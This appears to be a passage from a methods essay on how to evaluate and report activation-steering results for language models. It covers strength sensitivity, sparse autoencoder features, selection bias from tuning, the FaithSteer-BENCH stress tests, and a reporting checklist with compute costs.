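FLAS's result doesn't show how much the other methods gain from per-concept tuning, because measuring that requires running each of them at one strength too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using the single strength that gave each method its best average AxBench-style score. The comparison is part of SteerScope, an evaluation suite the team released in October 2026.

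The table sets their results beside AxBench's, all for layer 20. The fixed-strength figures are gains over the unsteered model, on 50 concepts.

| Method | 2B, tuned per concept | 2B, one strength | 9B, tuned per concept | 9B, one strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no strength to tune) | 0.731 | 0.844 | 1.075 | 1.028 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.449 | 0.630 | 0.576 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.322 | 0.346 |
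| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.079 |

The gap between the two columns doesn't measure sensitivity alone, because the experiments also used different training texts and concepts. The difference of means even scores higher with one strength than with many, which would be impossible on matched data. Still, the three steering methods come in the same order under both rules, which suggests that per-concept tuning didn't create that part of AxBench's ranking. Sparse autoencoders lose at least half their score, as one would expect if different features need different strengths, although subtracting the unsteered model's score could account for some of the loss.

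FLAS fell below prompting in this comparison, scoring 0.615 on the smaller model and 0.854 on the larger. Training data is a more likely reason than strength. Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts, whereas its developers used about 16,000 and found that it overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The search selected strengths of T = 2.5 and T = 2, close to the value Jin and colleagues used, so strength is probably not the reason.

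### Comparing whole curves

Testing a method at a single strength can make it look better than it is, so Yang and colleagues also compared methods across their full range, usually 14 strengths. They plotted how strongly the output expressed the concept against the average loss on eleven other measures, including fluency, school-level knowledge, maths, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. Stronger expression generally came with greater losses. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the custom-written prompts without also causing a greater average loss.

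How good A-PSR looks depends on the measure. The method learns a direction for each layer and a gate that adjusts the strength for every token. At one fixed strength, it beat prompting on the AxBench-style score by 0.947 to 0.844 on the smaller model and by 1.180 to 1.028 on the larger. But on the eleven other measures, it lost an average of 11% to 12% of each measure's range. A user who needs the concept to be unmistakable may accept this trade-off.

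Giving all eleven measures equal weight in the average is also a choice, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, still no method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weightings in which a few measures dominated, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

Prompting appears in these plots as a single point because it has no strength to sweep, but its wording is also a kind of setting. The suite includes an alternative prompt with a blunt instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the larger model, this prompt raised the concept rating by 1.45 and cut relevance to the instruction by 0.51, compared with 1.08 and 0.04 for the custom-written prompts. A search over wordings might move prompting's point a long way.

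The amount of training data can also change how the methods rank. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR scored below prompting on both models, with 0.628 against 0.785 on one and 0.914 against 1.062 on the other. Yang and colleagues kept the strength they had chosen with the full data. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples can need a lower strength, so some of A-PSR's shortfall may come from not retuning the strength for the smaller dataset.

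They also left each method's strength unchanged when they switched the instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, most methods expressed the concept about as strongly as before, but 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English strayed further from the instruction. FLAS kept only 43% of its overall gain, while prompting kept all of it. Choosing a new strength for each language might have recovered part of the loss.

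### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has its own direction and usually a label. To steer a model toward a concept, one amplifies a feature whose label fits that concept. AxBench took its features and labels from an automatic pipeline. The method scored poorly in that benchmark, and the result became a well-known argument against it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem was the choice of features. People usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a word won't necessarily make the model write that word. One of their examples, a feature that responds to "primary", would not have been useful at any strength. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

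They suggest a quick test. First, they multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the words the feature should promote. Then they amplify the feature tenfold on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and check how probable the most favoured of those words becomes. This is the feature's output score. The table shows the results on the 9-billion-parameter model when they kept only features that scored at least 0.1.

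| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that well-chosen features make sparse autoencoders competitive with methods such as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. But much of the improvement appeared before any filtering. The rerun alone accounts for 0.10 of the total rise of 0.36 at layer 20, and for 0.25 of 0.33, or about three quarters, at layer 31.

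The rerun used a different judge model and different instructions from AxBench, and it chose the strength using word counts and perplexity instead of the judge's ratings. AxBench also takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five responses. For example, one response might be fluent and on concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), while another is fluent and relevant but misses the concept (0, 2, 2). Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so their average score is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first always gives a score at least as high as AxBench's method does.

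The sparse autoencoder's 0.470 at layer 31 doesn't show that it is the better method, because ReFT-r1's 0.401 comes from the original procedure. Filtering also drops the concepts attached to the rejected features, while ReFT-r1's average still covers all 500 concepts.

In a second rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels by matching features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They tried 20 strengths per feature, with 20 responses at each, and used cross-validation to choose the strength on some responses and score it on others. With tags from several forums, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score but still scored below prompting.

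Jørgensen and Hansen say that they chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one value throughout. However, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength in AxBench independently for every concept. In a control experiment, Jørgensen and Hansen took 100 random features with their original labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. This suggests that most of the gain came from better-matched features and labels rather than from the choice of strength. Some may also have come from easier concepts, since the prompting score rose with the new labels too.

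The two rebuttals disagree about how much filtering features by output score helps. Removing the filter changed Jørgensen and Hansen's results only modestly, while using it nearly doubled the average for Arad and colleagues at layer 20. Together, the rebuttals make a fair case that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders by choosing features badly. But neither tested ReFT-r1 or a difference of means on its own concepts with its own judge, so it is unclear where sparse autoencoders now rank among steering methods. SteerScope's fixed-strength results don't settle this, because that suite didn't filter features by output score.

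### The luck of the best setting

Suppose 14 strengths work equally well, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the 14 scores will exceed the true score by 1.7σ on average. The excess is 0.56σ with 2 settings and 2.5σ with 100, because each extra setting is another chance of a large positive error. If experimenters choose the best setting and report its score on the same data, this excess favours the method with more settings.

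Random error in the scores also widens the sensitivity gap, because per-task tuning picks the highest-scoring setting on each task, and that setting may have scored highest by luck. With three tasks, three equally good strengths and an error of 0.05 in each score, the expected gap is 0.018 even for a method with no real sensitivity.

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the bias from choosing a model by its test score in AutoML, where software searches for the best model to make predictions from a table of data. Their tool, Orcetra, had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best one, while its two competitors used the test data once. They compared the highest test score with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The difference grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy.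 A standard bound for K candidates, σ√(2 ln K), was about five times as high.

The bias was small because all the candidates were scored on the same test rows. An unusually easy set of rows raises every score together, so it gives no candidate an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.96 cuts it to a fifth.

Zhang and Zhao don't find a large bias in accuracy, but it affected the ranking more. Under a corrected procedure, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 of those 25 percentage points, and most of the rest came from unequal computing time, because Orcetra had been overrunning its limit. Unequal effort is also a risk when comparing edits, as with the different search grids for HDMI and its rivals.

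The small figure for accuracy probably doesn't carry over to edits judged on a handful of prompts. In the original AutoML comparison, the median dataset had about 28,000 rows, a fifth of them for testing. AxBench scores each concept on five instructions. FLAS's scores for a single concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across responses, so an average of five has a standard error of about 0.19. If the errors were independent, the best of 14 such averages, one for each strength, would be too high by about 0.33, which is more than the difference-of-means method's AxBench score. The strengths share their instructions, but the model samples a new response at each one, so the errors should be less correlated than in AutoML. If half the variance were shared, the excess would still be 0.23.

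AxBench avoids this bonus by scoring on separate instructions. Noise still affects which strength is chosen, because five responses are often too few to identify the best one. A wrong choice lowers the score more for a method with a narrow peak than for one with a flat curve, so even AxBench's rule penalises sensitivity a little.

Yang and colleagues chose strengths on the same data they used for their main curves, which they acknowledge may make the chosen settings look slightly too good. But they made only one choice per method, based on the average over as many as 500 concepts. If scores vary between concepts as much as FLAS's do, that average has an error of about 0.01, and the score for the best of 14 strengths would be too high by at most 0.02. Choosing the best strength separately for each concept and reporting that same score would inflate the results far more, however many concepts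 there were, because every concept's score would be biased upward and averaging wouldn't cancel the bias.

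## What should a paper report to show that its result is robust?

A paper should report its best score and show how its result changes with the settings, tasks, inputs and training examples. Much of this needs no new experiments, because researchers who sweep a strength already have the score at each strength they tried. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead put each steering method through demanding tests at a single strength. None of the eight combinations of model and method they judged passed every test, but testing one strength per method can't show whether the method would have passed at a better one.

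### Effect and side effects on the same axis

A paper should report both the effect and the coherence of the outputs at a range of strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) steered OLMo 2 7B at a series of strengths while it worked as a tool-using agent. The measured effect was 0.995 at a strength of 30, close to the maximum of 1, and −0.005 at 43. Reporting only the best effect would make a strength of 30 look nearly perfect, and testing only 43 would suggest that the vector does nothing. The coherence scores change both conclusions, because only 23% of the outputs were coherent at 30 and 1% at 43.

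A paper that fits a curve to its results should also plot the measured points. In one of Pinto's cases, the effect rose and then fell as strength increased, which the fitted S-curve couldn't follow. The curve implied that the agent needed a strength about 20 units higher than the same model in chat to reach half the full effect, but the measured points crossed the halfway mark about 4 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

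Effects and side effects can share a vertical axis if they have the same units. Yang and colleagues convert each side effect into a loss:

loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

When both measures are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 out of 2 and a fall in exam accuracy from 60% to 40% are both losses of 0.2. It helps to plot the losses separately before averaging them.

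Their plots of effect against average loss let readers compare methods whose strengths have different units. But the plots don't show strength, so readers can't see how easily a user could set it too high. The main curves also stop where the concept score peaks, and the decline after that appears only in the complete sweeps. A second plot against strength that continues past the peak would show both how easily a user could go too far and how the score then declines.

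Reporting results at negative strengths also helps show whether an effect depends on the direction of the edit. In Gemma 2 2B, some weak positive edits raised MMLU scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the gains don't seem to come from just any small disturbance to the model.

Which side effects a paper measures matters as much as the plot. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish damage to general abilities, to closely related behaviour, and to that related behaviour when the inputs change. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. With a method designed to preserve justified refusals, Llama 8B complied with 93% of such requests instead of 84%. MMLU accuracy fell by one point, and the safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

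The same score fell from 0.55 to 0.30 when a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safeguards) came before the harmful request. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. A paper that reported only general ability and ordinary harmful requests would have missed most of the damage.

### The width of the useful range

A user who can't repeat the tuning needs to know how far the strength can be from the best value before the result gets worse. One measure is the range of strengths that score within a stated margin of the best score and also meet the quality limits.

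For example, when Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered summaries towards simpler language, the best simplicity score was 0.94, and scores stayed within 5% of it from α = 0.5 to α = 1.5, a factor of three. If fluency must also be at least 0.9, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1, a factor of two. These limits are approximate, because the true upper limit could be anywhere between 1 and 1.5, the next value tested.

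Expressing the range of α as a ratio makes it easier to compare across methods than a difference, because the units cancel. The paper should also report the size of the effect, since a vector that does nothing gives the same score at every strength and so has an unlimited range. The margin should be larger than the noise in the scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, a margin of 1 point will put the ends of the range at arbitrary strengths.

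Ding and colleagues prefer a strength on a plateau to one at an isolated peak, but only to break near-ties, and they don't report how wide the plateau is.

### What a straight-line slope can hide

Some papers reduce the curve to a single number. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, score a model on multiple-choice questions by the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one. They average this score over the questions at each of seven strengths (−1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5), fit a straight line to the averages by least squares, and call its slope the steerability. Braun uses the same slope and strengths.

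Because the strengths are evenly spaced around zero, the slope reduces to

slope = Σ αm(α) / Σ α² = Σ αm(α) / 7

The unsteered score is multiplied by zero, so it does not affect the slope. The scores at ±1.5 count three times as much as those at ±0.5.

The table shows two invented curves with the same slope.

| α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
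| Steady rise | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rise and fall | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On the first curve, more strength always helps. The second peaks at α = 0.5, and by 1.5 the model is less likely to choose the wanted answer than without steering. The fitted line has a slope of 0.4 for both because the second curve's steep fall on the negative side offsets its drop on the positive side. Reporting R², the share of variation that the line explains, would show the difference, since it is 1 for the first curve and 0.43 for the second. Reporting all seven averages, which are already available, would be better still.

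The slope is a reasonable summary over a narrow range where the response is nearly linear. Tan and colleagues chose logits instead of probabilities partly because logits are more likely to respond linearly. Even if the response is perfectly linear, a paper also needs to report a separate measure of text quality.

Comparing two contexts at a single strength has a similar weakness, because the result can depend on the strength chosen. Pinto divided the effect of steering an agent by the effect of steering the same model in chat. In all five cases suitable for this comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths, meaning steering looked stronger in the agent, and below 1 at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

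### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues compute a slope for each question to find the inputs on which steering backfires. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition, counting the questions on which steering lowers the logit difference relative to the unsteered model, mostly at α = 1. Across 36 datasets, about a third of questions moved the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

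The two definitions can give different results. A question that follows the rise-and-fall curve in the table has a positive slope but moves the wrong way at α = 1.5. The share at a single strength is more relevant to a user who will run the model only at that strength.

A paper should also show the size of the changes, for example in a histogram. A vector with no real effect might move half the inputs slightly in the wrong direction, which is harmless, while another might help half the inputs a lot and harm the rest just as much. For a multiple-choice test, the paper can also give the share of questions on which the model switched from the wanted answer to the unwanted one. For generated text, it should score several samples per prompt, because some scores will fall by chance.

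Splitting results by question format can help explain the failures. Tan and colleagues balanced how often the wanted answer was A or B, yet steering still worked better towards A on some datasets and towards B on others. Part of the apparent effect may therefore depend on the answer's label rather than the behaviour.

### How FaithSteer-BENCH tests a fixed strength

Ding and colleagues study six models, eight behaviours and four steering methods. The behaviours include refusal, hallucination and self-preservation, all in multiple-choice form. They choose one strength for each method on each model and use it in every test. This matches practical use, because a user can't retune a steering vector for each prompt.

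Their main measure is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. The benchmark has three tests.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Target probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance between inputs of at most 0.02 |
| Preserved ability | Average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks falls by at most 2 points |
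| Stress | The model keeps at least 80% of its target probability under the worst of six changes |

The six changes are building the vector from a tenth of the data, giving the model a role, telling it to take a particular stance, relabelling the answers, translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

The full set of verdicts covers one behaviour (refusal), four models and two methods, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI).

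| Model | Method | Target probability, unsteered and steered | Change in ability, points | Lowest share kept under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA | 0.65, 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI | 0.65, 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | CAA | 0.67, 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ITI | 0.67, 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62, 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
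| Qwen 2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62, 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42, 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42, 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

No combination passed the control test. All four combinations that used CAA preserved ability, but none that used ITI did. Only CAA on Gemma passed the stress test.

The control test is demanding. ITI failed it despite raising Gemma's accuracy from 32% to 74%, because the target probability reached only 0.64 and the effect varied too much between inputs. Failures aren't limited to refusal. Ding and colleagues also report scores on unmodified questions for eight behaviours, four models and four methods, and none of the 128 combinations meets all the control requirements.

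The variance limit is useful because it penalises methods that help some inputs and harm others. A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the changes followed a bell curve with the minimum average gain of 0.15, about one input in seven would still move in the wrong direction.

### What the fixed strength and the stress test leave unclear

Ding and colleagues' main selection rule is to choose the strength that gives the best control on separate calibration data, using a quantile of the scores across datasets. The rule ignores ability, which may put methods at a disadvantage in the second test. At a strength of 20, ITI lowered Llama 2 7B's ability by about 11 points. At 10, it might have kept most of the control with a much smaller loss, and a response curve would show whether it did. But they also describe balancing steering strength against coherence in their search, so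 it is unclear how far control alone determined the choice.

The list of tested values also shows that a weaker ITI edit might have suited Gemma better. The tested strengths were every even number from −2 to 24, and the chosen strength was 20 for three models but 2, the lowest positive value tested, for Gemma.

Base64 was the worst change, or tied for the worst, in all eight combinations in the stress test, and seven of the eight would have passed without it. Under Base64, every target probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would score by guessing between two answers. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the test provides little evidence about steering.

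The 80% rule is also easier to pass for methods with weak control. Any method that starts at or below 0.625 can fall to 0.5, the level of guessing, and still pass. The one combination that passed started at 0.58 and fell to 0.48. Llama 2 7B with CAA ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it started at 0.77.

A fairer measure would subtract the unsteered model's score under the same change, as Yang and colleagues do when they translate prompts. Tan and colleagues go further by building a second vector under the changed prompt and dividing the original vector's slope by the new one's. If both vectors do poorly, the changed prompt is hard to steer on, but if only the original does, it has failed to transfer.

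### Results for each task

Ding and colleagues' scores also show why an average over tasks isn't enough. On Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI raised the target probability by 0.07 on average over the eight behaviours, but lowered it by 0.14 on two, a preference for immediate rewards and the survival instinct. CAA raised it by 0.13 on average and by at least 0.04 on every behaviour. A table with one row per task shows this, and a summary can give the lowest score next to the average.

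The lowest score tends to fall as a study adds tasks, so a method tested on 40 tasks will usually have a lower minimum than an equally good one tested on eight. A low quantile, such as the score that 90% of tasks exceed, is easier to compare across studies. With only five or eight tasks, reporting every score is simpler.

Full tables also help readers find mistakes. For the unsteered model and all four methods, the Llama 2 7B scores for hallucination are identical to those for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), which suggests a copying error. The averages for ITI and CAA include both sets of scores, so a correction could change them slightly.

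For a study with a limited budget, adding behaviours may be more informative than adding a second model. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. That result covers only two models and doesn't show whether the same strength works best in both.

### Uncertainty from inputs, examples and seeds

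A paper should state which kind of variation its intervals cover. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to measure uncertainty from the choice of concepts. They redraw the concepts at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, recompute the scores each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They use the same redrawn concepts at every strength to keep the comparison between strengths fair.

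These intervals don't include variation from the choice of training examples, so the researchers test that separately. They build each edit from five different sets of 24 examples, then report its average benefit and how much the benefit varies between sets. The strength and test prompts stay the same, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't add to the variation.

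A study needs to test more vectors when each one is built from few examples. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely in direction. With 200 to 500 examples, different samples gave almost the same vector, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Repeating the sampling is therefore essential with 20 examples but may add little with 300, at least for difference-of-means vectors like theirs.

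Using more examples doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt format. The same study built vectors with seven formats, and similarities between pairs of vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors performed about equally well on average, so one format may be enough to measure performance, but not to show that a model has one particular direction for a behaviour.

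A paper should also report the number of test questions. Most accuracies in FaithSteer-BENCH are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour. With 50 questions, three more correct answers are enough to meet the required gain of 5 points. An accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points at that sample size, so small differences between methods on one behaviour could easily be noise.

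### The grid and the amount of tuning

A paper should report every value tested for each method, the number of tuning examples and the rule used to choose the final setting. Readers need this information to judge whether the best value lay at the edge of the tested range, and how much selection bias and separate tuning for each task contributed to the score.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a way to include tuning effort in the result itself. They plot the best score a researcher should expect after trying n settings at random. If N tested settings have scores s₁ to s_N in increasing order, then

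expected best of n = Σ sᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

Suppose method X scores 0.9 at one strength and 0.2 at four others, while method Y scores 0.6 at all five. With one try, X has an expected score of 0.34 and Y has 0.6. X's expected best score rises to 0.54 after three tries and passes Y's after four, at 0.61. A paper that reported only the best scores, 0.9 and 0.6, would not show that Y is the better choice for someone who can make only three tries.

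Dodge and colleagues found this kind of reversal in sentiment classification. Logistic regression did better than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten settings, and the network did better beyond that.

The calculation needs no new model runs, so it is easy to add to a paper. It fits best when the user must choose several settings together, such as the layer, the attention heads and the strength. It is too pessimistic for strength alone, because a user can lower the strength when the text breaks down instead of searching at random.

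### Advice from research on adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. Research on them uses the same gradient methods as many representation edits and has had similar problems with settings. A weak attack can make a model look secure, just as a weak edit can make a property look unused. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on avoiding this mistake.

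Some researchers who study adversarial attacks recommend plotting success against the perturbation budget instead of reporting one budget. This also works for representation edits if the same plot shows side effects. An attacker usually wants any failure within the budget, but a researcher who edits a property also wants the rest of the activation to stay intact. For causal probing, the two curves should be completeness and selectivity.

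They also advise checking that more steps no longer change the result. For a gradient edit, a paper can show this by reporting the scores of the guiding probe and a validation probe at K and 2K steps, with the same budget.

Another of their checks is that a larger budget never makes the attack less successful. Every edit allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2, so a good optimiser should do at least as well on its own objective at the larger budget. If the guiding probe's score falls as the budget grows, the optimiser or its step size is probably at fault. The rule doesn't apply to selectivity, which usually falls with a larger budget, and a one-step method may break it by overshooting.

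Choosing the best edit strength separately for each test input would overstate what a user could achieve with one fixed strength. Researchers commonly make a similar per-input choice when testing a defence, running several attacks on each input and counting the defence as broken on that input if any attack succeeds. That is reasonable for defences because the test is meant to measure the worst case.

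### A checklist

| What to report | Does a small study need it? |
|---|---|
| The effect, text quality and one unrelated ability at every tuning strength, including zero | Essential |
| The layer, token positions, vector scaling and relative strength | Essential |
| Every value tested for every method, and the rule for choosing one | Essential |
| The number of tuning examples, with separate test data | Essential |
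| Test scores at zero, half, one and two times the chosen strength | Essential |
| The width of the useful range, with its margin and quality limits | Essential; needs no extra runs |
| A score for every task | Essential; needs no extra runs |
| The share of inputs that move the wrong way, and by how much | Essential; needs no extra runs for multiple-choice questions |
| Intervals from redrawing the test inputs | Essential; needs no extra runs |
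| Random vectors of the same length as the edit | Essential, but a subset of the prompts is enough |
| For gradient edits: the norm, ε, K and η, and a check with twice as many steps | Essential |
| Vectors from new samples of examples | Can omit if each vector uses several hundred examples |
| Related behaviours and changed prompts | Can omit, except before real use or when the edit affects safety |
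| The complete response curve on test data | Can omit |
| Several models and prompt formats | Can omit if the conclusions are limited to the one tested |
| The expected best score after n tries | Can omit, though it needs no extra runs |

### What one sweep costs

The compute needed for this checklist depends mainly on how much text the model generates. The example in the table is a study of one steering vector at one layer, run at eight nonzero strengths and at zero. The study tunes on 100 prompts and 200 multiple-choice questions, then tests on five tasks with 100 prompts each and on another 500 multiple-choice questions. The table counts each generated response and each multiple-choice answer as one model run.

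| Step | Full version: responses | Full version: answers | Small version: responses | Small version: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning at nine strengths | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Testing at nine strengths, or four in the small version | 4,500 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Four more vectors at the chosen strength | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five random vectors, on 500 prompts or 100 in the small version | 2,500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
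| Total | 9,900 | 6,300 | 3,400 | 3,800 |

The full version therefore takes 16,200 runs and the small one 7,200. Rating every response for both effect and quality adds 19,800 calls to a judge model in the full version and 6,800 in the small one. Building a vector from 200 pairs of examples takes another 400 short runs. Searching ten layers instead of one would multiply the number of tuning runs by ten, adding 24,300 runs to either version, so a study with little computing time should first use a few prompts to narrow the choice of layer.

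The evaluation by Yang and colleagues takes about 47,000 runs per strength, or 658,000 for one method at 14 strengths on one model. Most of these runs come from testing hundreds of concepts on many benchmarks. A study of one behaviour can plot a full response curve with a small fraction of the runs.
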